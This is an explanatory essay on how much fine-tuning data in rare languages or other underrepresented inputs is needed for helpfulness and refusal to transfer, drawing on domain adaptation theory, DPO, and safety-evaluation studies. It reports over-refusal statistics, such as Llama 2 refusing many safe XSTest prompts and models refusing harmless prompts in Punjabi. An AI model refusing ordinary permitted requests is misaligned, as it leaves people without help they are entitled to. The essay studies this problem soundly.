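# How much fine-tuning data from a rare kind of input is needed for helpfulness and refusal to transfer to it

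## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, a late and comparatively small stage of training. Most fine-tuning examples are English conversations, but people also use the models in many other languages, with phrasings that the examples never contained, and as agents that carry out tasks with software. Developers cannot write examples for every such use. Whether a model is helpful and refuses harmful requests in these uses therefore depends on how far the trained behaviour transfers without further examples and, where it does not transfer, on how few added examples are enough.

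An early sign that helpfulness can transfer to a rare kind of input came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of some 110,000 prompts in the dataset as English, and the researchers suspected that the true figure was 99% or higher because the classifier makes mistakes. InstructGPT still followed some instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. GPT-3 without this fine-tuning responded to the same request with three more story assignments.

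This evidence was thin. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the effect, did not count how often it occurred, and noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The evidence also covered only helpfulness. The people who rated answers for the training data were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and the finished model in most cases did what the user asked even when that could cause harm. We therefore can't tell from InstructGPT whether a trained refusal would have carried over to French.

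### Pretraining, SFT and DPO

A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example requests paired with the desired answers, until an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers from hired contractors.

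Many developers then add a step that learns from comparisons. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning moved the main model towards answers that the second model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with the second model. Each example is a request x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, and training minimises

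−log σ( β · [ log( p(A|x) / p₀(A|x) ) − log( p(B|x) / p₀(B|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this step, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. This training makes A more likely relative to B and puts most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In refusal training, A would be a refusal and B a harmful answer.

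SFT and DPO both use a fixed set of examples, so a researcher can count the Swahili examples, add more, or leave them out.

### Share, number and variety

An input distribution is a kind of input with its own statistics, such as requests in Swahili, requests phrased as questions, or tasks given to an agent. A distribution is underrepresented in fine-tuning when its share of the fine-tuning examples is zero or far smaller than its share of the inputs the model receives in use. Source data come from the well-represented distribution, usually English chat, and target data come from the underrepresented one. Transfer means that a behaviour trained on source data appears on target inputs. Transfer is zero-shot if fine-tuning included no target data.

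"How much target data" can mean three things. The share is the percentage of the fine-tuning set made up of target examples, the number is the count of those examples, and the variety is how many kinds they include, such as how many languages.

In an invented case, a developer has 40 Swahili examples in a fine-tuning set of 4,000, a share of 1%. The developer then adds English examples until the set holds 400,000, which keeps the number of Swahili examples at 40 but cuts their share to 0.01%. Training goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the model once after each batch. With 64 examples to a batch, Swahili appears in roughly every second batch of the small set and in fewer than one batch in 150 of the large set, though one pass through either set includes all 40 examples. Transfer depends on the share if the long runs of English adjustments undo the Swahili ones, but on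 the number if the 40 examples have a lasting effect however much English surrounds them. An experimenter who replaces English examples with Swahili ones in a set of fixed size changes both the number and the share, and so cannot tell which mattered. Variety can change while both stay fixed, since ten examples each in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu and Yoruba have the same number and share as 40 in Swahili.

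InstructGPT's non-English share was tiny, between 1% and 4% or lower still. But 1% of 110,000 prompts is 1,100 and 4% is 4,400, far more than the few dozen non-English examples in some later experiments. (The total includes prompts held back for validation, so the model trained on fewer.) Variety was also high, with at least 20 languages, including Swahili and Tibetan according to the classifier. Share, count and variety can't be separated here, so any of them might explain InstructGPT's response to the French prompt about a frog.

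Variety in a dataset is also weak evidence of how well it covers any one language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of about 20 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, found that claims of multilingual coverage routinely fail to hold for individual languages.

### What pretraining already supplies

Pretraining exposure is the amount of text from the target distribution that the model processed before fine-tuning. GPT-3 had a fair amount of exposure to languages other than English. According to *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021), English made up 93% of its training text by word count, and many other languages shared the rest. GPT-3 could therefore already write French before it was fine-tuned into InstructGPT, and fine-tuning only had to train it to follow instructions in French.

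A model may handle a language well even though its fine-tuning data contains no examples in that language. A developer may also translate a few hundred fine-tuning requests into a language that barely appeared in the model's pretraining data. If the model already handles the language well, a small amount of fine-tuning data in it might be enough to bring out helpfulness and refusal. But a model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to learn to judge its harmfulness from 40 examples.

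Experimenters choose every fine-tuning example but often have to guess how much of a rare kind of input the model saw in pretraining. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) found that developers disclosed very little about the languages in their pretraining text, except for BLOOM and the OLMo models. For the Falcon models, the paper had to estimate the languages by running a classifier on a sample of about 320 million documents, but the sample did not include other text that Falcon's developers had added.

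"High-resource" and "low-resource" are rough labels for languages with a lot of or little text available for training, and the cutoff varies between studies. The audit of safety datasets classifies Swahili as mid-resource, below French and above Hausa, while a joint test by government AI safety institutes counts it among the lower-resourced languages. Two studies' results for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover languages with quite different amounts of training text.

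### Measuring helpfulness and refusal

Helpfulness and refusal trade off, so improving a model's score for one can worsen its score for the other. The usual measure of refusal is the unsafe-answer rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so an evaluation should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful ones.

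*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an English test that pairs 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), with 200 unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. Most of the unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model fully or partly refused fewer than 2%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. The paper attributes the false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. This matters for transfer because a model that reacts to alarming words may refuse in a new setting without recognizing harm.

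Recent models also need to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the dangerous phrases in harmful prompts with slots, translated the templates, and filled the slots with either harmful or harmless terms. Across 60 languages, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless counterparts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so true over-refusal is probably lower. Both models were given the same prompts, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain the ninefold difference between them.

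A low over-refusal rate in English can't replace a measurement in the target language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, one Mistral 7B model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates of the models tested.

A model can also appear safe because it is unable to comply with a harmful request. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests in six languages but had to discard the copyright questions, because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, which it could not write fluently. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, calls a harmless answer "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood the request, and labels safety and understanding separately. Without the label for understanding, a drop in competence looks like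 successful transfer of refusal.

### Model judges and their errors

Few research groups can hire speakers of every language they test, and most studies use another language model, called a judge, to score responses. A judge can be a general model given scoring instructions or a guard model, which is a classifier built to decide whether a request or an answer breaks a safety policy. *AfriGuard* (2026) distinguishes guard models from refusal detectors, which determine only whether the model declined. The crudest detectors search for stock phrases. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) used one to estimate GPT-4o's refusal rate on Kazakh prompts at 28.2%, and warned that it can mistake polite or idiomatic refusals for compliance.

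Simple arithmetic shows what a weak judge does to a result. Let u be the true unsafe-answer rate, s the fraction of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the fraction of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

s·u + f·(1 − u)

Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests unsafely in the target language. If the judge catches half of those answers and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 20%, and refusal seems to have transferred far better than it did. If the true rate is 5%, but the judge is less accurate in that language and flags 30% of safe answers while catching 90% of unsafe ones, the measured rate is 33%. When a training method lowers the true rate, the measured drop is the real drop multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers it flags. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the measured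 drop is only 40% of the real one.

Errors of this size occur in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), where two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 Guard, scored the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The unsafe-answer rates were similar for Korean, at 37.8% with Gemma and 36.1% with Qwen, but for Swahili they were 55.9% and 14.7%. Safety fine-tuning in English appeared to lower the Swahili rate by 22.5 points with Gemma as the judge and by 4.4 with Qwen. Against human labels on 50 prompts per language, Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% in Korean to 70% in Swahili, and Gemma's from 88% to 64%. This check is imperfect because the human raters read Korean translations of the answers.

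The problem also occurs in languages with plenty of text. In the report of the institutes' joint test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Swahili was not one of the six. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which the judge tended to rate as acceptable.

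*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges in 25 languages and found that their verdicts agreed poorly across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither model size nor multilingual training directly improved agreement. Newer judges can do well on a narrow task. In *RedVox*, GPT-5.5 was given worked examples in each language and scored 0.94 out of 1 against human labels when deciding whether a speech model had understood the request.

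Such checks against human judgment remain uncommon where they matter most. A survey of 33 papers, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), found that researchers often rely on a single judge model and tend to trust it too much. Small samples add to the problem. Gaikwad reports a 24% unsafe-answer rate for one set of Yoruba prompts, but notes that the figure rests on six answers labelled by a guard model and that no Yoruba speaker had verified them.

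## What domain adaptation theory predicts

Domain adaptation theory studies learners that are trained on one input distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. Its main results concern classifiers, so they fit refusal better than helpfulness, since refusal can be seen as classifying requests into those to refuse and those to answer. Several of the results cover a learner with many labelled source examples and few labelled target ones, such as a developer with 10,000 English examples and 40 Swahili ones.

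### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed a learner that gives weight α to its error on the target examples and 1 − α to its error on the source examples. From a fixed class of rules, the learner picks the rule with the lowest value of

α · (error rate on target examples) + (1 − α) · (error rate on source examples)

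A rule is any function that assigns "refuse" or "answer" to every request, and the class might contain all the rules that a given network can compute. Training uses only the source examples at α = 0 and only the target examples at α = 1. A developer who mixes the two sets and trains without weighting in effect sets α to the target examples' share of the mixed data.

With n source examples and k target examples, the true target error of the chosen rule is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

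e + 4 · √(α²/k + (1 − α)²/n) · √(2d · log(2(n + k + 1)) + 2 · log(8/δ)) + 2(1 − α) · A

where A = V/2 + u + λ.

The term e is the lowest target error of any rule in the class. The long middle term allows for chance, since a small sample can make a bad rule look good. It shrinks as the samples grow and increases with d, the capacity (VC dimension) of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1,601 for a linear classifier with 1,600 features. A high weight on a few target examples makes the middle term large, because α²/k is then large.

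The last term covers the ways source examples can mislead. V is the divergence between the source and target distributions. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Suppose one rule refuses requests that contain alarming English words and another refuses requests with harmful intent. If they agree on almost all English requests but disagree on half of the Swahili ones, V is at least about 1, which adds 0.5 to A. Estimating V requires only unlabelled inputs, and u allows for the error in that estimate.

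λ is the combined source and target error of the single rule that does best on both distributions together. It is small for a model that understands both languages. For a model that can't read Swahili it is large, because no rule that the model can compute works in both, and more English examples won't change that. A developer can't estimate λ without labelled target examples, which are the thing in short supply.

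Zero-shot transfer is the case α = 0. More source examples then shrink the middle term, but the bound never falls below e + 2A.

### How much weight the target examples should get

Without the constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on α is

F(α) = √d · √(α²/k + (1 − α)²/n) + (1 − α) · A

F is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

√d · (α/k − (1 − α)/n) / √(α²/k + (1 − α)²/n) = A

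The left side is the sampling error that the learner adds by moving a little more weight to the target examples. The right side is the error from divergence that the move removes. At α = 1 the left side equals √(d/k), whatever the number of source examples. So once k reaches d/A², the learner should ignore the source data altogether, even an infinite amount of it. With D = √d/A, this threshold is k = D². Below the threshold the best weight is

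α* = k/(n + k) · [1 + n / √(D²(n + k) − nk)]

The fraction in front is the target share, and the bracket is the number of times by which the best weight exceeds that share.

Take a small class with d = 100 and a divergence of A = 0.5, so that D = 20 and D² = 400. With 10,000 source examples the formula gives these values:

| Target examples | Target share | Best weight α* | F at the best weight |
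|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.593 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 0.581 |
| 200 | 2.0% | 15.6% | 0.561 |
| 300 | 2.9% | 30.4% | 0.537 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 100% | 0.500 |

With 40 target examples, the best weight is about six times their natural share, which a developer could approximate by repeating each target example six times. But the gain is tiny. F is 0.600 with no target data, 0.598 with the 40 examples at their natural share, and 0.593 at the best weight. In this example, careful weighting can't make 40 examples as useful as 400.

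In the formula, the share of target examples and their number also have different effects. Suppose, in the invented case, that the set grows from 4,000 to 400,000 examples but still has only 40 in Swahili. The Swahili share falls a hundredfold, but with the same d and A, the best weight on the Swahili data falls only about twelvefold, from 4.3% to 0.34%. The developer should therefore count each Swahili example about 4 times as heavily as an English one in the small set and about 34 times in the large one. In both sets, the English data become useless at 400 Swahili examples, because that threshold depends only on the number of target examples. Below the threshold, the best weight depends on both sample sizes.

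Ben-David and colleagues give the same formula, and with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715 they put the threshold at about 3,130 target examples. They also describe a second threshold, below which a small source sample is not worth using, but their formula does not produce one. For any k below D², a single source example makes α* less than 1. This makes little difference, since α* is then very close to 1. The constants matter much more. With the theorem's own constants and logarithms and δ = 0.05, the threshold in the worked example rises from 400 target examples to about 37,000.

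The paper's experiments suggest that the shape of the bound is more reliable than its size. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other product categories as sources. They estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell the two categories apart, and treated λ as negligible. The bound did not accurately predict the size of the true error, and they considered their samples much too small for it to do so. But the bound and the measured error had similar curves when plotted against α, and the α that minimised the bound gave low error in every case. Adding target reviews lowered the error and raised the best α.

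The advice to drop the source data past D² comes from the bound, and the actual error may behave differently. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) studied the same kind of weighted training in several classical statistical models. They found that extra data can lower the target error even when that data is unrelated to the target. This is explained by Stein's paradox, which says that when many quantities are estimated at once, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary fixed point can reduce the total error. The benefit depends on choosing the right weights, which Jain and colleagues predict using a fitted scaling law.

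### What a source example is worth

Divergence can be a poor guide to transfer. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives a simple example in which inputs are numbers and the correct class changes at ½. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and target inputs from 0 to 1. Source data alone can drive the target error to zero, because half of the source inputs fall in the target's range and locate the change as well as target examples would. Yet the divergence is large enough to suggest that a learner with only source data could not get its target error below ¼.

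Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore compare the two distributions through excess error, the error of a rule beyond that of the best rule in the class. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies, for every rule in the class,

(excess error on target)^ρ ≤ C · (excess error on source)

If ρ = 1, a rule that is nearly right on the source is nearly right on the target, up to the factor C. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, a rule with 1% excess error on the source can have 10% on the target. This happens when few source inputs lie near the boundary between the classes. For example, English fine-tuning data might contain many plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests but few borderline ones, while Swahili users often send borderline requests. A misplaced boundary would then cause few errors in English but many in Swahili. The exponent depends on direction, so transfer from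 Swahili to English could be easier than the reverse. The exponent can be below 1 if source inputs are concentrated near the boundary, in which case a source example is more useful than a target one.

The best achievable excess error on the target, up to constants and logarithms, is the smaller of

(d/n)^(1/((2 − b)ρ)) and (d/k)^(1/(2 − b′))

where b and b′ describe how clean the labels are in the source and the target, from 0 (no restriction on noise) to 1 (low noise). Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that a learner can reach this rate without knowing ρ and that no learner can beat it on every pair of distributions with that exponent. By contrast, Ben-David and colleagues proved only an upper limit on the error.

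*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) states that n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, if the labels are equally noisy in both distributions and we ignore d. By this estimate, 10,000 source examples are worth 10,000 target examples at ρ = 1, 100 at ρ = 2 and 10 at ρ = 4. Adding 40 real target examples would therefore make a negligible difference at ρ = 1, help at ρ = 2 and outweigh the source data at ρ = 4. Matching those 40 with source data alone would take 40 source examples at ρ = 1, 1,600 at ρ = 2 and 2.56 million at ρ = 4.

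These figures are orders of magnitude at best, and both noise and capacity can change them. At ρ = 2, with b = 0 for the source and b′ = 1 for the target, the 10,000 source examples are equivalent to 10 target examples instead of 100. With the capacity term d restored, the effective number is d · (n/d)^(1/ρ). For d = 100, that gives 1,000 at ρ = 2 and about 316 at ρ = 4, so forty target examples would be too few to dominate at either value.

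A developer can use the same rates to decide how much to pay for target data. Suppose labels are clean, d = 100, ρ = 2 and the goal is an excess error of 5%. Ignoring constants, the developer needs either 100/0.05 = 2,000 target examples or 100/0.05² = 40,000 source examples, so it is worth paying up to 20 times as much for a target example as for a source example. Hanneke and Kpotufe also designed a procedure for a developer who doesn't know ρ. It spends growing budgets on both kinds of data until either sample is good enough, and its total cost is close to that of the cheaper option.

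All of this assumes that the best rule for the source is also a best rule for the target. If it isn't, the best source rule has excess error on the target that only target data can remove. This assumption explains much of the disagreement with Ben-David and colleagues. Their bound includes a penalty for divergence whether or not the two distributions share a best rule, so source data always eventually hurt. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's setting, a shared best rule has no excess error on the target, and more source data keep helping, though very slowly if ρ is large.

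Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, studied a related case in which the inputs are alike but the labels differ in reliability. For example, the source data might be a large set of labels from online crowd workers, and the target data a small set from experts. They assume that the more likely label for each input is the same in both sets. A number γ measures how much weaker the source signal is. If the probability of a "harmful" label is ½ + g in the target data, it is at least about ½ + g^γ in the source data. With γ = 2, crowd workers might be right only 66% of the time on a request that experts label correctly 90% of the time, and only 51% of the time on one that experts label correctly 60% of the time.

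The effective number of source examples is then n^((2s + q)/(2γs + q)), where q is the number of input features and s, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the label probabilities change between similar inputs. With s = 1 and γ = 2, 10,000 source examples are equivalent to about 460 target examples if there are two features, and about 2,700 if there are ten. However, the error falls much more slowly with either kind of data when q is large. The result is relevant to a developer whose English refusal labels are plentiful but inconsistent. It does not cover requests that a model should refuse in one setting and answer in another.

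### When a few target examples are enough

Under the rates above, a learner with both samples does about as well as it would with only the more informative one. A small target sample therefore adds little unless it is more informative than the source sample. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) identifies problems where a learner does much better with both samples than with either alone, because the two supply different information.

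The simplest example has two numerical features and an outcome that depends only on the first. In the source data the two features are always equal, so a rule that uses the wrong feature predicts perfectly, and no amount of source data can show that the rule is wrong. In the target data the features vary independently and the wrong rule predicts badly, so a few target examples are enough to reject it. The source data can then be used to fit the rule that uses the right feature, as precisely as the number of source examples allows.

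Refusal could have this structure. If alarming words and harmful intent nearly always occur together in English fine-tuning data, a rule based on words and a rule based on intent score about the same on that data. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused safe prompts with alarming words, which fits a model that has partly learned the word rule. Suppose the word rule is wrong on half of the target requests. The probability that it gets ten random target requests all right is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%. Even if the class contained a million different rules that were each wrong half the time, 30 target examples would expose all of them with a probability above 99.9%. A few dozen target examples would be enough to rule out such rules, and the number would not have to grow with the amount of English data.

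Hanneke and Kpotufe describe when this works by considering the rules with excess error below ε₁ on the target and below ε₂ on the source. Each limit reflects what the corresponding sample can establish. A good learner can guarantee a target error roughly equal to the worst among the rules that meet both limits. Combining the samples helps if requiring both limits excludes bad rules that would meet either one alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that combining never helps in this way when the class of rules and the loss are both convex, as in ordinary linear regression. Neural networks do not form a convex class, so the theorem does not rule out this benefit for them.

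The training method matters too. If a learner pools all examples and the source labels contradict the target labels, it adopts the more common label. With 10,000 source labels for one answer and 40 target labels for the other, it is wrong on every target input. The outcome depends only on the target examples' share of the data. A different learner first finds the rules compatible with the target sample, then uses the source sample to choose among them. Its performance depends on the number of target examples, and this order protects it from contradictory source labels.

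Fine-tuning, as *Help Me Help You* defines it, first keeps the rules that do well on the source, then uses the target examples to choose among them. If source and target share a best rule, this matches the best rate achievable from either sample alone. It can fail if every rule that does well on the source does badly on the target, because the learner discards the right rule before it looks at the target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe constructed a procedure that is close to optimal in all of these cases, but it is mostly a theoretical device, and nobody has a version for large networks.

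### Several languages as sources

A mixture of sources can be closer to the target than any one of them. Ben-David and colleagues proved a version of their bound for several sources that measures the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. If Swahili requests resemble a mixture of Arabic and Zulu requests more than they resemble either, the mixture gives a smaller bound on target error. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier version of this work, shows that weighting the sources unequally can lead to much lower target error than ordinary training.

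However, adding languages does not guarantee an improvement. Hanneke and Kpotufe's paper on multitask learning considers a learner given many datasets of the same small size, all with the same best rule. When labels are noisy, no method that uses only the data can guarantee that error falls as the number of datasets grows, even though a learner that knew which datasets were close to the target could achieve a lower error. Ranking the datasets by closeness is enough to recover most of this benefit, and the best choice may leave some of them out. When labels are clean, pooling all the datasets is nearly optimal.

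More favourable results need stronger assumptions. *Beyond the Black Box (2026)*, a survey of language-model theory, describes a proof that training on several sources gives a tighter error bound than training on each alone, if the model has enough capacity and the sources have sufficiently similar parameters. For this to apply to languages, a model would have to represent requests similarly across them internally, and whether it does has to be measured.

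### Why the numbers do not carry over to language models

The bounds are far too loose to be useful for large networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 domain adaptation bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its full bound. They tested four that they could compute, in some cases after adapting them, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. In their basic form, all four were vacuous, guaranteeing only that the error rate was below some number greater than 100%.

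For a language model the classical bound is even less informative. The capacity of common kinds of network grows faster than the number of parameters, so 7 billion is a low estimate of d for a model with 7 billion parameters. With 10,040 examples, √(d/(n + k)) is then about 835, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The threshold d/A² for A = 0.5 is 28 billion target examples, and below it the best weight is almost exactly the target share. Taken literally, the formula implies that a developer should mix the examples without weighting them, but a bound this loose doesn't justify that choice.

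Divergence is just as troublesome across languages. Ben-David and colleagues approximated V by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Such a classifier tells English from Swahili almost perfectly, which pushes the estimate of V to its maximum of 2 and makes the bound vacuous for any α below ½. Yet a model may treat an English request and its Swahili translation similarly. A useful divergence would have to ignore differences that do not affect the decision to refuse. The exact V is intractable to compute for neural networks because it is defined over the whole class of rules.

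Breitholtz and Johansson obtained some informative bounds with a method that resembles pretraining. They trained a network briefly on part of the data, then measured complexity by how far further training moved the network from that starting point. This makes the bounds depend much less on the size of the network. But the best of them requires that every target input could also occur in the source, which isn't true when the source is English text and the target is Swahili.

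The theory also leaves out several features of fine-tuning:

- It treats each answer as right or wrong. An answer that opens with a warning and then helps with a harmful request does not fit, and neither does the quality of a story or an explanation.
- It assumes independent examples. Forty translations of closely related prompts contain less information than 40 unrelated requests.
- The learner in these theorems finds the rule with the lowest error on a fixed dataset, so the order of the examples has no effect. If long runs of English batches undo what a model learned from a Swahili batch, nothing in the bounds reflects it.
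- The classical theorems start from a blank class of rules, while a pretrained model may already know the target language well.

The exponent ρ would summarise much of this in one number, but nobody appears to have measured it for refusal in a language model. An experimenter could train a series of models on growing English datasets and plot the logarithm of excess error in Swahili against the logarithm of excess error in English. The slope would be an estimate of 1/ρ for the rules that training reaches. *Data Scale, Not Latency, Shapes Cross-Lingual Encoder Transfer in Streaming ASR (2026)* reports a comparable measurement in speech recognition. The advantage of starting from a multilingual checkpoint rather than an English one shrinks with the hours of target-language training data, with an exponent of about 0.92, so doubling the data cuts the remaining advantage almost in half. This exponent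 describes a difference between two starting points, so one can't convert it into ρ.

### Recent theory for pretrained models

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning (2026)* derives a bound that covers language models that predict text, rather than only classifiers, and accounts for the pretrained starting point. The bound splits the loss in performance into a gap from limited training data and a gap from the difference between training and test distributions. The second gap grows at most with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution, a measure of how surprising test inputs are to someone who expects training inputs.

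The paper is about easy and hard training examples, but its shift term can also be applied to a rare language. If English and Swahili requests never coincide, and Swahili has share r in the training mixture, the divergence for a Swahili test set is log(1/r), which is infinite at r = 0 and finite once any Swahili is present. Its square root is about 2.1 at a share of 1% and 3.0 at 0.01%, so cutting the share a hundredfold raises it by less than half. The term depends on the share of Swahili, not on the number of Swahili examples. An alternative form of the bound uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. That distance is 1 − r, or 0.99 and 0.9999 for the same two shares, so it barely changes, and a developer can't use either form to determine whether 1% is enough.

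Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, analysed pretraining and fine-tuning as two steps, though in linear regression. The learner first fits the source data, then fits the target data with a penalty for moving away from the source solution, much as β in DPO keeps a model close to its frozen copy. Both tasks have the same true coefficients and their inputs vary along the same directions, but that variation falls off across directions at a different rate in each task. Under some conditions, the two-step method's error falls with more data at the best rate possible using both datasets, which is strictly better than the rate using either dataset alone.

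The combined rate is better only if the target inputs concentrate on far fewer directions than the source inputs and the source sample grows more slowly than the target sample. A rare language does not fit these conditions. With many more source than target examples, the best rate in this model is that of one of the two datasets. Shabanzadeh and colleagues also found that when combining does help, the best settings for the source step depend only on the source data. This is more encouraging for developers, because one pretrained model can then serve many targets without adjustment for each. They also ran experiments on language models, which they regard as evidence that similar effects may arise beyond linear regression.

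*LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization (2026)* proves an error bound for fine-tuning Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on little data. Fine-tuning is unnecessary when the pretraining and target data have the same distribution. Otherwise, the error falls as the number of target examples grows, even if pretraining was poorly matched to the task. The paper studies numerical optimisation, so the result does not cover language or refusal.

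*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds (2026)* studies a task closer to refusal. It computes bounds for a Twitter hate-speech classifier that takes as input the internal features of a language model, such as Gemma-4-E2B. Only the small classifier is trained, which keeps the problem manageable. A guard model could have this design. But when a chat model writes its own refusals, fine-tuning has changed the whole model, and its behaviour in Swahili depends on all of those changes.

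## Experiments on rare data in general: number, share and threshold

The bounds from domain adaptation theory are too loose for a developer to work out how many target examples to collect, but experiments can measure this number. Researchers train the same model many times, vary how much of the training data comes from one group, and test each version on that group. Many of these experiments use photographs, medical images or invented facts instead of refusals, so their numbers do not apply directly here. They still help show when the number of examples from a group matters, when the group's share of the training data matters, and when neither does.

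### Separate effects of a group's count and the total

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trained classifiers on five datasets and split each dataset into two groups. In one, a neural network judged whether the thing in a small photograph travels by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). In another, a simpler model predicted the star rating of a book review, and the groups were history and fantasy books. They varied the size of each group and the total, and fitted the error on a group with

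σ² · k^(−p) + τ² · N^(−q) + δ

Here k is the number of training examples from the group and N is the number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is error that any example helps to reduce, and δ is error that remains however much data there is. Rolf and colleagues illustrate the split with a linear model in which two groups have the same slopes but different baselines. Both groups' data help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data can help to estimate its baseline. In refusal training, the shared part might be the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the separate part might be the way Swahili speakers phrase a request.

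For animal photographs, the fitted values are σ = 1.9, p = 0.47, δ = 0.0011 and a τ of practically zero. With 500 animal photographs, the predicted error is 1.9² · 500^(−0.47) + 0.0011, or about 20%. The predicted error falls to 14% with 1,000 animal photographs and to 5% with 10,000. The number of vehicle photographs does not affect the prediction, so the predicted error for 500 animal photographs is the same in a set of 1,000 photographs as in a set of 10,000, although their share drops from 50% to 5%.

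The pattern is almost the opposite for history reviews, where adding more fantasy reviews lowers the error more than replacing some of them with history reviews. The fitted values are σ = 0.16, p = 0.074, τ = 2.5, q = 0.37 and δ = 0.41. The error is the average distance in stars between the predicted and the true rating. With 2,500 history reviews in a set of 25,000, the three terms are 0.014, 0.147 and 0.41, which add up to an error of 0.572 stars. Replacing 2,500 of the fantasy reviews with history reviews lowers the error only to 0.571. Adding 25,000 fantasy reviews instead lowers it to 0.538, even though the share of history reviews drops from 10% to 5%.

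So the same law covers a group that needs its own data and a group that mostly needs more data of any kind. It has no separate term for share. Because Rolf and colleagues did not allow τ² to be negative, it also can't represent a case where other groups' data do harm. The law adds the contributions of the two kinds of data, whereas the rates with transfer exponents use the better of the two.

Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the fitted numbers, since many different values fit the data about equally well. In one test, they fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre and used it to choose the mix for a new training set of 5,000. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. Even so, on whichever genre had the higher error, the recommended mixes gave a lower average error than either an equal split or the genres'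 natural proportions.

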